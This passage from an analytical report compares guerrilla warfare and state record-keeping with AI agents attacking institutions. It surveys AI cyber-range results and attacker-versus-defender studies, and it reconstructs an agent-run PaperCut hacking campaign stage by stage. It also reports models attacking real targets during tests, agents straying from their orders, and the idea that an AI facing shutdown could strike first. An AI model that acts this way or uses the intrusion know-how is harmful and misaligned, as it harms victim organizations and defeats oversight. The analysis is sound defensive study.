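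To see how information starvation works, Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had about ten soldiers for every armored vehicle, while the 101st had 68 for every vehicle, most of them unarmored. The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot, and up to 90 of them included Iraqi forces. The larger task force around the 4th had 35,000 soldiers but sent out only 169 patrols a day, and its soldiers mostly stayed in their vehicles. Lyall and Wilson judge the 101st a relative success and the 4th a relative failure, although the 101st's area was more rugged and had nearly twice as many inhabitants. The comparison, which they call suggestive, has weaknesses. The 4th's area included Saddam Hussein's birthplace, one of the researchers had served in Iraq as a division's chief of plans, and only 25 soldiers and marines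 answered the survey.

If mechanized armies are worse at identifying rebels, they should kill more civilians. In a later study, *Rage and the Machines*, Mehrl (2023) tested this using new data on armored vehicles from 1989 to 2016 and data on how many civilians each side deliberately killed. He found no such link, but rebels killed more civilians when they faced more mechanized armies. Mehrl thinks that armor reduces the information an army gets but also makes it stronger in combat, and that these effects may cancel out in how the army treats civilians. The army results would also be consistent with armor having no effect on how many civilians an army kills, and Mehrl describes the wider debate as unresolved.

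Institutions risk repeating this mistake when they automate. A bank that replaces branch staff with fraud-detection software may respond faster but lose the clerk who knew that a particular customer would never send money abroad.

### How states learned to read their subjects

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, is the standard account of how states acquired such knowledge and what they lost by writing it down. It describes early modern rulers who knew little about their subjects' wealth, land or even names. To collect taxes and conscripts, they had to make society legible, so they imposed permanent surnames, standardized weights and measures, and mapped who owned each field. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered families to take surnames from a printed catalogue so that officials could match the same person across lists.

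Each of these records leaves something out. Scott's best-known example is the German foresters who replaced mixed woodland with even rows of a single species, which were easy to count and sell. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did badly because the tidy forest lacked the undergrowth, insects and fungi that the soil had depended on, none of which had appeared in the foresters' tables. Scott argues that the practical knowledge people pick up by doing a job in one place is especially hard to put in a table.

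In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), Scott described people who stayed out of the state's reach. The kingdoms of mainland Southeast Asia depended on rice, which grows in fixed fields and ripens at a predictable time, so a tax collector could count it and carry it away. People who fled to the hills moved their fields every few years and grew root crops, which they could leave in the ground until they needed them. An army could hardly follow them in the rainy season. Swamps offered similar protection, and people escaping slavery lived for generations in the Great Dismal Swamp of Virginia and North Carolina.

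Living beyond the reach of the state had a disadvantage, because the slopes that slowed soldiers also slowed trade. Scott limits his argument to the period before about 1950, after which roads, aircraft and telephones brought most of the hills under government control. The historian Victor Lieberman has objected that Scott overstates how many hill people were fugitives, and argues that many farmed as they did simply because it suited the land. Even on Lieberman's view, the hills were harder to govern than the valleys.

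A record that helps a government to govern can also help anyone else who obtains it. Scott reproduces a map that Amsterdam's statistics office drew in May 1941, under German occupation, on which each dot stood for ten Jewish residents. The occupiers used the map and the city's lists of residents in the roundups, and eventually deported 65,000 of the city's Jews. Dutch officials had built up the population registry for ordinary administration. Members of the resistance tried to destroy it by fire in March 1943, but most of the cards survived.

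A company's staff directory, network diagrams and payment approval rules are the same kind of map for an AI agent. An agent that steals them can learn in minutes whom to impersonate and which payments are too small to need a second signature. The company needs these records, but it can avoid keeping them all in one place and can leave a few checks to people who recognize one another's voices. Anyone who relies on the stolen copy will also be misled by its errors, as the foresters were.

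### Couriers against sensors

In the summer of 2002, the US military ran an exercise called Millennium Challenge, which cost about $250 million and involved 13,500 people. The American side, Blue, was meant to show how sensors, databases and fast communications would defeat an enemy in the Persian Gulf. A retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the enemy side, Red. Micah Zenko, who studies how organizations test their own plans, describes the exercise in *Millennium Challenge* (2015).

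Blue expected to listen in on Red's communications, so Van Riper avoided radio. He sent orders by motorcycle courier, hid signals in the call to prayer and used lights to launch aircraft. When Blue demanded his surrender, he struck first with a mass of missiles and small boats, and within minutes had "sunk" an aircraft carrier and more than a dozen other ships. The organizers restored the fleet and restarted the exercise. They ordered Red to leave its air-defense radars exposed and forbade it to shoot at aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper stepped down as commander in protest, and Blue won.

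He said that the organizers had rigged the exercise to confirm ideas that had just failed. Defenders of the exercise replied that thousands of real troops were waiting to practice their part, which they could not do if the war ended on the first day. They also said that the simulation had put the fleet unrealistically close to shore and represented its defenses poorly. The military later conceded in its own report that the restrictions on Red had ended up scripting the result.

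The simulation illustrates that electronic eavesdropping cannot intercept messages carried by motorcycle couriers, although one flawed simulation cannot establish how a real battle would have gone. Couriers are slow, but this hardly mattered because Red had planned its attack in advance and needed only a signal to start. They would have worked much less well in a battle that changed every ten minutes. An institution that expects AI agents in its network might likewise use runners and paper for a few rehearsed actions, such as disconnecting the payment system, but could not run a complicated response that way.

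Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, generalizes Blue's problem in *The Capability/Vulnerability Paradox and Military Revolutions* (2019). She argues that digital technology makes armed forces more effective but also more vulnerable as they come to depend on it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a supply unit using satellite navigation completes 90 out of 100 deliveries, but only 30 when the enemy jams the signal, while a unit with paper maps always completes 50. The digital unit does better on average as long as jamming affects fewer than two-thirds of its deliveries. But an enemy who can choose when to jam will target the deliveries that matter most. If the digital unit also practices with maps, so that it never completes fewer than 50, it keeps the benefit of satellite navigation without most of the risk.

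Schneider worries most that, in a crisis, dependence on digital systems gives the enemy a reason to attack those systems first and gives their owner a reason to use them before losing them. An autonomous AI system that expected its operators to shut it down could have a similar incentive to act early. An AI agent run by a criminal usually has less at stake, because the criminal can start another one.

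### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 has tested digital dependence on a far larger scale. Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself by satellite navigation. In testimony to the US Congress in 2024, the defense researcher Daniel Patt said that about 70% of these shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming of the radio signals the shell depended on, the hit rate for the same design was 6%.

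Small drones have a similar weakness, because most need a radio link to a pilot. In *Meatgrinder* (2023), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organization, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and that Russia had a major electronic-warfare system about every ten kilometers of the front.

Both armies looked for ways around the jamming. Some drones now trail a thin optical fiber back to the pilot. Jammers can't block this link, but the spool adds weight and the fiber can snag or break. Other drones carry software that keeps steering toward a chosen target after the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organization in Washington, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

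Jamming therefore pushed both armies toward more autonomy. It hurts a machine that can finish the job by itself much less than one that needs instructions from elsewhere. Defenders who plan to stop AI agents by cutting their connections should expect the same response. Hardware limits that response, because a large model in a distant data center cannot fit on a drone, and cutting its connection still stops it. Even the autonomous drones in Bondar's account work alone only for part of a flight. People build them, charge the batteries, carry them to the front and usually choose the target. Simulated air combat largely leaves out this friction.

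Ukraine also shows how quickly this sort of terrain can change. Russia took decades to clear the Chechen forest, but only about six weeks to make Excalibur shells almost useless. An institution that tests its defenses once a year may be testing them under conditions that no longer apply.

### Targeting in the Iran war

Signals and sensors were also central to the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers select targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

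The cause is still in dispute. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by November 26. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

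Striking a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not prove that verification was impossible, because many people can check targets at once and can start before the war does. If each target needed two hours of an analyst's time, an army could check a thousand in a day with 84 analysts working around the clock, and it can find that many. The pace does mean that somebody had to plan for verification, and that a mistake in the records would reach the pilots sooner.

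If the main cause was an outdated record, the failure was in legibility. The database would have described the building as it had once been, and faster software would have acted on the error sooner without making it easier to notice. If officers ignored warnings, someone had done the checking, but the process gave that person no power to stop the strike. Over-reliance on AI could have made either failure worse. Requiring a human decision is a safeguard only if the person has enough time and information to refuse.

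No AI system fought a human institution here, so the case is weak evidence about such conflicts. It is better evidence about what may happen when an institution speeds up its decisions. Doing so improves its tempo ratio but can also remove the time in which somebody would have found a mistake. That time matters most before irreversible actions, such as the strike on Minab.

### Where the insurgency analogy fails

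AI agents seem to have much in common with guerrillas. They can strike at many points, avoid the enemy's main strength and disappear. They can also hide among legitimate software, since a hostile agent's requests to a website may look like those of any customer's program. A company that blocks all automated traffic to stop one attacker is somewhat like an army that punishes a whole village, because both drive away people who did nothing wrong.

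The resemblance between guerrillas and AI agents is weaker when it comes to supplies. Guerrillas need food and recruits, and they need the people around them not to inform on them. Fearon and Laitin argue that rebels do not have to be popular, because rebels who know a village well can find out who talked to the army and threaten that person. An AI agent usually depends on a data center that somebody else owns, and it cannot easily frighten the owner. An owner who discovers what the agent is doing can switch off the machine, whereas few governments have ever had that much control over a rebel army's food.

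That control depends on finding the machine first. An agent can run on computing power stolen from 50 companies without their knowledge, and none of them sees the whole operation. A server in a country that ignores foreign court orders provides the kind of political sanctuary that greatly helped the rebels Lyall and Wilson studied. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can also run it on private hardware without asking a cloud company.

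Disabling agents one by one may achieve little, because operators can restart them. But unlike guerrillas, copies of an agent tend to fail in the same way, and a defender who captures the agent's file can run it thousands of times in a laboratory to find out what stops it.

Arreguín-Toft's point about patience is the part of his theory that applies least well to conflicts between AI systems and institutions. He assumed that the stronger side was the attacker, often far from home, and could give up without losing anything essential. A hospital attacked by AI agents is already at home and cannot stop treating patients. Lyall and Wilson found that foreign occupiers were 59% less likely to win than governments fighting insurgents in their own country, other things being equal. Institutions defending their own systems are more like those governments than the occupiers, and often even more like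 the people the occupiers were trying to control.

The analogy may work better in reverse, since AI agents resemble the mechanized army in some respects. They are fast and powerful, get their supplies from elsewhere, and know a place mainly through its records. The hospital's staff know things those records may leave out, such as which doctor never phones at night and which door sticks. If the agents take over the network, the staff can fall back on paper, telephones and one another, much as Scott's farmers retreated to the hills. Like the farmers' retreat, this would involve a sacrifice, because a hospital working on paper treats fewer patients. The staff also could not hold out indefinitely if the agents controlled the power supply or medicine deliveries.

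People with their own aims fought on both sides of every war described here, so these wars resemble directed attacks more than autonomous conflict. An AI system with its own aims would at first have no local population to shelter it. It might not need one if it already ran, with permission, in the data center of a company that earned money from it. The people best able to switch it off would then be those who depended on it most, and it could keep their support by being useful, without threatening anyone.

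## Controlled tests of AI agents in networks, markets and physical work

Testing AI agents under different conditions is close to rerunning a war on different ground, which historians cannot do. For example, testers can put an agent into the same network with and without defenders, or have it run a shop in a simulation and then in a real office. Scores from different domains do not share a scale, so comparing agents with people doing the same task, or with the same agents under changed conditions, is more informative.

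### Company networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, a task the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. The table shows later results on this network and two others.

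| Published (2026) | Simulated network | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| July | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
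| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Cooling Tower includes industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed it in April only because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the following month that the newer version had finished it. Kimi K3's single success also matters because its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, later released the model's weights, as TechInformed notes, so no company can cut off access to it. By then the best American models had finished The Last Ones in six and seven of ten attempts.

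Zero Energy is the hardest of the three networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that it has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to solve it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The network took five months to build, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that this doesn't show how long a person would need to solve it. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and a configuration error gave it more internal access than they intended.

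No security team was monitoring any of these three networks. This matters most for Zero Energy, because the attack was slow. If a team could notice and stop an intruder within two hours, the tempo ratio for a median run would be 2/15.4, or about 0.13, well below the level at which speed favors the agent. If the team took 24 hours, the ratio would be about 1.6. The test cannot show which response time is more realistic.

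Human baselines for long attacks are mostly estimates, but RAND, an American research organization, has measured people on shorter tasks. Its participants had eight hours and help from 2025 chatbots, and almost none solved the harder challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude agents, which solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. These challenges had no active defenders either.

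In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker against several simulated networks, first without a defender and then with AI agents defending. On one network of six machines and another of 30, the attacker's score fell from 100% to zero under the best defensive arrangement. On a simulated military intelligence network, the number of machines it captured fell from all 16 to none. On an ordinary enterprise network, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier pace and cut the number of captured machines by 45%, but did not keep it out.

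On the enterprise network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one, but it lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as were lost with no defender. It failed to replace stolen credentials and locked itself out. Detection is only one part of response time, and fast detection helps little if the response is wrong. On the military network, the smaller model did as well as the larger one because the network was already well secured.

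These results may overstate how well defense works. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell security tools or training networks, and simulated defenders can shut down services such as email without disrupting anyone's work. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, had AI agents attack and defend at the same time and required defenders to keep services available. It reported no statistically significant difference between attack and defense in those contests.

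### Simulated markets

In markets, a trader's profit depends on what other traders do. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which a few informed traders know what an asset is worth, other investors trade for unrelated reasons, and the price responds to everyone's orders. The informed traders were simple learning programs that tried different order sizes and increasingly repeated those that had paid well. They could not exchange messages, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they still earned more than economic theory predicts for competing traders. The study used theory as the baseline because no people took part.

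An invented example shows how this can happen. Two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price. Every share they buy raises the price by $1, and they pay the final price for all of them. If each buys four shares, the price rises by $8, so each trader earns $4 a share, or $16 in total. Neither can earn more by changing only its own order, which makes this the competitive outcome. If each buys only three, the price rises by $6, so each earns $6 a share, or $18 in total.

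A trader can earn more, $20, by buying four shares while the other buys three, but the price then rises by $7 instead of $6. The second trader cannot see the first one's order, but it can see the price. Suppose it has learned to respond to an unexpectedly high price by going back to four shares for a few rounds. The first trader gained $2 once and now loses $2 in every round of retaliation, so after two rounds it is worse off. Over thousands of rounds, both programs can learn that small orders earn the most.

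Dou and colleagues call this a price-trigger strategy. It works when there is little random trading, because otherwise a $7 rise might mean only that some unrelated investor bought a share. It also requires many investors who pay little attention to information about the asset's value.

Where those conditions fail, the programs can reach the same outcome through a flaw in how they learn. Suppose a program places a large order just as a burst of random trading makes it unprofitable. The program gives large orders a low score and stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would show the loss was bad luck. It does correct scores that are too high, because it keeps placing those orders. If all the programs share this bias, they trade cautiously and profit from one another's caution.

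In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it means having a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper denies any "agreement, communication, or intent". He is right about the ordinary meaning, but the lack of an agreement also makes the behavior harder for institutions to detect. A regulator who looked for messages between traders would find none, even though the market would be less competitive and its prices less informative.

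*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, newer work by Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, gives the programs an explicit ability to plan. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presented it in October. The simulated market includes investors who buy because prices have risen, and others who want to bet against a bubble but have limited means. The planning programs buy together and push the price up. The trend-followers then push it further, and the programs profit from the bubble they started. The same scheme works in reverse with falling prices.

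Coordinating to create a bubble is harder than coordinating to hold back orders. Once a bubble is large, each program has an incentive to sell before the others. If one program deviates early and no bubble forms, the others have few ways to punish it. The programs still learned, without communicating, layered versions of the price-trigger rule that dealt with both problems. When trend-following was strong, they settled on strategies that destabilized the market.

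This danger comes partly from the terrain, since the scheme needs trend-followers to exploit. A circuit breaker might help because it reacts to the price, without anyone having to prove an agreement. Trading agents built on language models may behave differently from these specialized programs. In the simulated auctions of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), they produced bubbles through biases much like those of human investors. Neither simulation included a regulator who could change the rules, or the lenders, brokers and exchanges that have been involved in real crashes.

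### Freelance work and a small shop

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that professionals had been paid to complete, in areas such as design, architecture and video. Human judges decided whether each agent's result was at least as good as the freelancer's. The median project had taken the freelancer about 11.5 hours and cost $200. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at a high effort setting, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra.

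No one in this test tries to stop the agent, so it measures competence more than advantage in conflict. It is still relevant to autonomous conflict because an agent may need money. Claude Mythos 5 got stuck during its intrusion because it couldn't pay for a phone number. An agent that can complete two in five freelance projects has a legal way to earn money, if it can open an account and pass the identity checks.

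Running a shop takes less skill and more dealing with people. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the testing company Andon Labs, gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine to manage over many months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. Its results varied widely, and its worst run ended with slightly less than the original $500.

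Anthropic and Andon Labs then opened a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic reported in *Project Vend* (2025) that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran the shop for about a month and lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave Anthropic employees a discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. It also ignored a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks worth about $15. Andon Labs' staff had to restock the shelves because the agent could order goods but not carry them.

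Much of the difference probably came from the customers, who responded to prices according to a formula in the simulation, whereas the employees bargained, pleaded and tried to trick the agent. Later in 2025, a second phase with newer models and better tools largely eliminated the loss-making weeks. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* ran a similar machine in their newsroom and talked the agent into giving its stock away, partly by using forged company documents, and the machine finished more than $1,000 in debt.

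The people in that experiment had time to adapt, and they exploited a weakness that few network tests measure. Newer models may be harder to fool, but the staff of a real institution could try the same approach. If it fails, unlike reporters, they can call the police or freeze an account.

### Robots and aircraft

Tests of physical work have produced much lower scores on much shorter tasks. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge asked simulated robots to do 50 household jobs, such as tidying a room. The winning system scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished jobs. People steering the same robots by remote control had recorded 10,000 demonstrations of about seven minutes each, whereas the attack on The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours. The challenge did not simulate the worn parts and flat batteries of real machines.

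Real robots have done better in some unfamiliar places. In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. It could put dishes in a sink or make a bed, though it made mistakes. Its performance improved as the company added homes to the training data. After about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well as one trained in the test homes. Both results are at least a year old, and forecasters disagree about how fast robots will improve.

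Simulations of air combat can leave out difficulties and risks of real flight. In August 2020 the US military research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, where a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated fights. The defense analyst Paul Scharre, quoted in BBC Science Focus, gives the score as 15 to zero and describes the program's "very high-precision, split-second gunshots". But the simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position at every moment, which no sensor on a real aircraft can do. The program also favored head-on gun attacks, which safety rules forbid in training because the aircraft could collide.

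DARPA moved such programs to a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, in December 2022. By September 2023 the aircraft was flying mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, at distances as short as 2,000 feet. Safety pilots were on board but did not have to take over during the fights. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and the programs had to follow rules about distance and safe flying. DARPA did not say which side won. The flights showed that an AI program could fly this kind of combat outside a simulator, but not that it kept its five-to-nothing advantage.

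In the physical world, AI programs no longer had perfect information and their mistakes had worse consequences, but fast reactions were still an advantage. A dogfight also suits an AI program because it is short and needs no negotiation. Like the drones in Ukraine, though, the aircraft needed people on the ground.

### Persuasion

An AI agent without a body can hire or persuade people to do physical work for it. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), the largest experiment on AI persuasion so far, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models, then measured how far their opinions moved on a 100-point scale. The settings most optimized for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. Filling the conversation with factual claims changed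 opinions more than tailoring it to the individual, but the most persuasive settings also produced more false claims.

The experiment had no human persuaders, so it does not show whether a person would have done better. It also measured political opinions rather than willingness to act. A participant risks nothing by moving from 40 to 56 on a question about taxes, but a bank officer who releases a forged payment may lose their job, and usually has a rulebook and a colleague to consult. Hiring people could be easier than persuading them, because a courier does not need to know why a parcel matters. In the office shop, the agent got its physical work done by asking for paid labor.

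### Conditions outside the laboratory

Tests usually reset after each attempt, while institutions learn from attacks. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of breaking into a network on any attempt. If it can make ten independent attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failure alerts the owner, who then closes the way in, its overall chance stays at 30%. The same test score can therefore mean that the network will almost certainly be breached or that it will probably be defended, depending on whether anybody notices the failures and acts on them.

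Laboratory agents also face no legal consequences. In the second phase of the shop trial, the agent was ready to agree to a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. It also offered to pay a security guard less than California's minimum wage. These mistakes were harmless in an office experiment, but a real company could have been fined or had a contract declared void. Like court orders, such penalties work only if somebody can identify the agent's owner.

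Test environments also contain unusually little deception. A file that appears to hold passwords normally does, whereas a defender can fill a real network with false ones. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that recognizes an AI attacker and silently redirects it to an isolated copy of the application. In its experiments with an attack program that criminals and spies already use, every real target stayed safe and every confirmed break-in happened inside the copy. Legibility usually favors agents, but a defender who controls the records can use it against them. This defense depends on recognizing the attacker without also sending real customers into the copy.

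People also chose the goal and supplied the computing power in all these tests, and usually provided the initial access in the network tests. The tests are therefore better evidence about directed attacks than about AI systems with their own aims. But test boundaries do not always hold. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked "real people and organizations" during AI Security Institute tests. This was overreach, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

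### Terrain or training data

Agents in these tests did best in networks and worst in physical work. Terrain could explain this ranking, since networks are fast, digitized and easy to read, while household objects are none of these things. Agents may also simply be better at what they have practiced more. The internet contains an enormous amount of computer code and security writing but few records of how much force it takes to open a stiff drawer, and training is easier when a computer can check automatically whether an attempt succeeded.

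If a low score comes from missing practice rather than terrain, more data should raise it even though the domain stays the same. π0.5 did improve in unfamiliar homes as Physical Intelligence added training homes. Scores on the Remote Labor Index also rose, from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. Freelance work was just as digitized at the start of that period as at the end, so terrain cannot explain the rise. Better models must account for most of it, whether they improved through more data, better training methods or more computing power.

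If terrain is responsible, changing the surroundings should change the result while the agent stays the same. In the experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, adding defenders lowered the result from 100% to zero, and new training data could not explain the fall because the agent had not changed. The shop experiment is weaker evidence, because the office trial used a newer model than the simulation and its customers behaved differently. Terrain and training data therefore both matter, and a single ranking of domains cannot separate their effects.

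Physical friction limits practice as well as action, so training data is scarce in the same places where acting is slow. A software company can copy a practice network a thousand times and let agents attack every copy at once, but a robot needs a real kitchen and someone to clean up what it breaks. At seven minutes each, 10,000 practice attempts would keep one robot busy around the clock for about seven weeks. Buying more robots can reduce the shortage, since 100 of them could finish those attempts in 12 hours, but they would still need kitchens, repairs and supervision.

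For a defender, why an agent scores low matters more than the score itself. If agents do badly on a hospital's scheduling system because they have never practiced on it, the hospital could lose that protection with the next model, or as soon as someone sells its records as training data. A rule that a pharmacist must hand over dangerous drugs in person does not depend on the agent's inexperience. With more practice, an agent might get better at deceiving the pharmacist, but it still could not open the cabinet itself.

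## Recorded attacks on computer networks

Tests on simulated networks show what an AI agent can do, but most of those networks had no defenders. Records of real attacks help fill this gap, especially when they include files recovered from the attacker. The fullest record of this kind comes from the August and September 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a program that schools, companies and libraries use to track and charge for printing. A PaperCut server usually connects to the system that manages an organization's user accounts, so an intruder who takes over the server may be able to reach much more of the organization's network.

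### The PaperCut campaign

GreyNoise, which had been watching one of the attacker's servers since early July, reconstructed the campaign almost minute by minute. The operator, probably a Russian speaker, created an empty workspace at 14:44 UTC on August 31. The agents studied PaperCut's security advisory, practiced on a small replica network and drew up lists of targets. At 18:39 they broke into their first real victim, in Australia, and by 21:00 they controlled its whole network.

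The mass attack began at 08:30 the next morning, with hundreds of agents running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They entered 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of September 2 they had entered at least 440 PaperCut systems in 48 countries. GreyNoise traced these to 395 organizations but could not identify the owners of some systems.

The whole campaign took the agents about 31 hours, an average of 14 systems an hour. At the pace of the first 26 seconds, they would have finished in under 20 minutes. Nearly half of the systems were still untouched at 23:12 on September 1, more than 14 hours after the mass attack began. Their owners had most of a day in which they could have saved their systems by disconnecting one server, if they had known they were on the list.

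They also had earlier warning. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers*, PaperCut announced on Thursday, August 27, that attackers were breaking into its customers' servers, and told customers to let only trusted addresses connect. It released two rounds of emergency patches the next day. The mass attack came the following Tuesday.

Suppose a school installs urgent patches within a week, and attacking agents need four hours to turn an advisory into a working attack. The school's tempo ratio is 168 hours divided by four, or 42. If the agents had needed two days, the ratio would have been 3.5 and the school would still have been too late. Patching on the Friday would probably have protected it, although the security company watchTowr found ways around some of the patches.

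Huntress, another security company, tracks about 2,500 PaperCut installations, and 47% of them were running versions so old that PaperCut had not issued a fix. Their owners had to upgrade the whole product first, but they could restrict access to the server immediately.

Criminals had also attacked PaperCut in 2023, when affiliates of the ransomware gangs Clop and LockBit used two publicly known flaws. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA dated the first of those attacks to mid-April, about five weeks after PaperCut released a patch. In 2026, somebody was using the new flaws before PaperCut knew about them, so no customer could have patched in time to stop the earliest intrusions. Huntress found only limited early activity, in two customers' systems. The mass attack came after disclosure, and the agents learned about the flaws from PaperCut's advisory and patches.

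The delay between patch and attack shrank from about five weeks to four days. AI may be the reason, but two cases are too few to show that, and nobody has shown whether the people who first exploited the 2026 flaws had help from AI.

### From 440 systems to 12 networks

Getting into a print server is only the first step toward controlling an organization. GreyNoise counted how many victims the agents went further against. The next steps were to collect passwords and other credentials, then to copy deeper secrets from the operating system or the wider network, and finally to gain an administrator account with power over every computer in the organization.

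| Stage reached | All victims | Education | All other sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System entered | 440 | 204 | 236 |
| Credentials taken | 280 | 129 | 151 |
| Deeper secrets taken | 147 | 67 | 80 |
| Full control of the network | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Fewer than 3% of the intrusions ended in full control. In those cases, the agents took between five and 144 minutes, and at one American high school they took seven. Few schools have anyone who could notice an intruder and respond that quickly, so once the agents were inside, the outcome depended on how the network had been set up.

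Defenses account for some of the narrowing. A firewall run by the internet company Cloudflare stopped the agents at one or more targets, and security software blocked some of their tools. Other failures had little to do with defense. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files on a server that the operator had left open to the public, including a list that sorted 291 failed targets by cause. In 60 of these cases, the agents could run commands but could not create the intended account. Nineteen of the 60 machines denied permission, at least 17 could not reach the kind of network the agents expected, and seven ran a different operating system.

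This variety in setups is a form of terrain, because an attack designed for the most common setup fails on the others even if their owners do nothing. This protection lasts only until the attacker adapts, and AI helped most with adapting in this campaign. The files recorded why each run had failed, what to change and which targets to try again. After one correction, the next run completed eight more targets.

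The attacker's choices also explain part of the drop from 147 to 12. GreyNoise found that the agents left many victims alone for days after the first intrusion, and that these delays came from inaction rather than resistance. The table is therefore not enough to calculate a success rate. Twelve successes would be a rate of 8% if the agents had seriously attempted all 147 networks, but 50% if they had attempted only 24. The failures were also not necessarily final, because on September 3 the operator's list still contained 367 failed or incomplete targets, and the software could retry each of them for up to 100 rounds.

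Nearly half of the victims were schools and universities. GreyNoise thinks this is probably because so many of them use PaperCut. Once inside, the agents took credentials and deeper secrets from them at almost the same rate as from other victims. The difference in full takeovers, seven against five, is too small to mean much.

### How much the operator controlled

Blackpoint Cyber concludes that the campaign is "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". The operator interrupted at least one long scan, and GreyNoise's timeline shows the system prompting for permission to continue. The timeline also shows no activity between 21:00 and 07:00 UTC on the first night (midnight to 10 a.m. in Moscow). GreyNoise does not explain the gap, but the attack may well have paused while the operator slept.

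The operator also did not fully control the agents. GreyNoise's figures include 20 systems in eight of the 28 countries that the agents were supposed to avoid. Nine of those systems were in South Africa, where the agents took full control of one network. The operator's files contain a later instruction to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new target lists. GreyNoise attributes the lapses to agents deviating from their orders, but they could also have been ordinary errors, since the agents used a free database to match internet addresses to countries, and such databases contain mistakes. In either case, someone who deploys hundreds of agents may end up attacking systems they meant to avoid.

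### The warnings of November 2026

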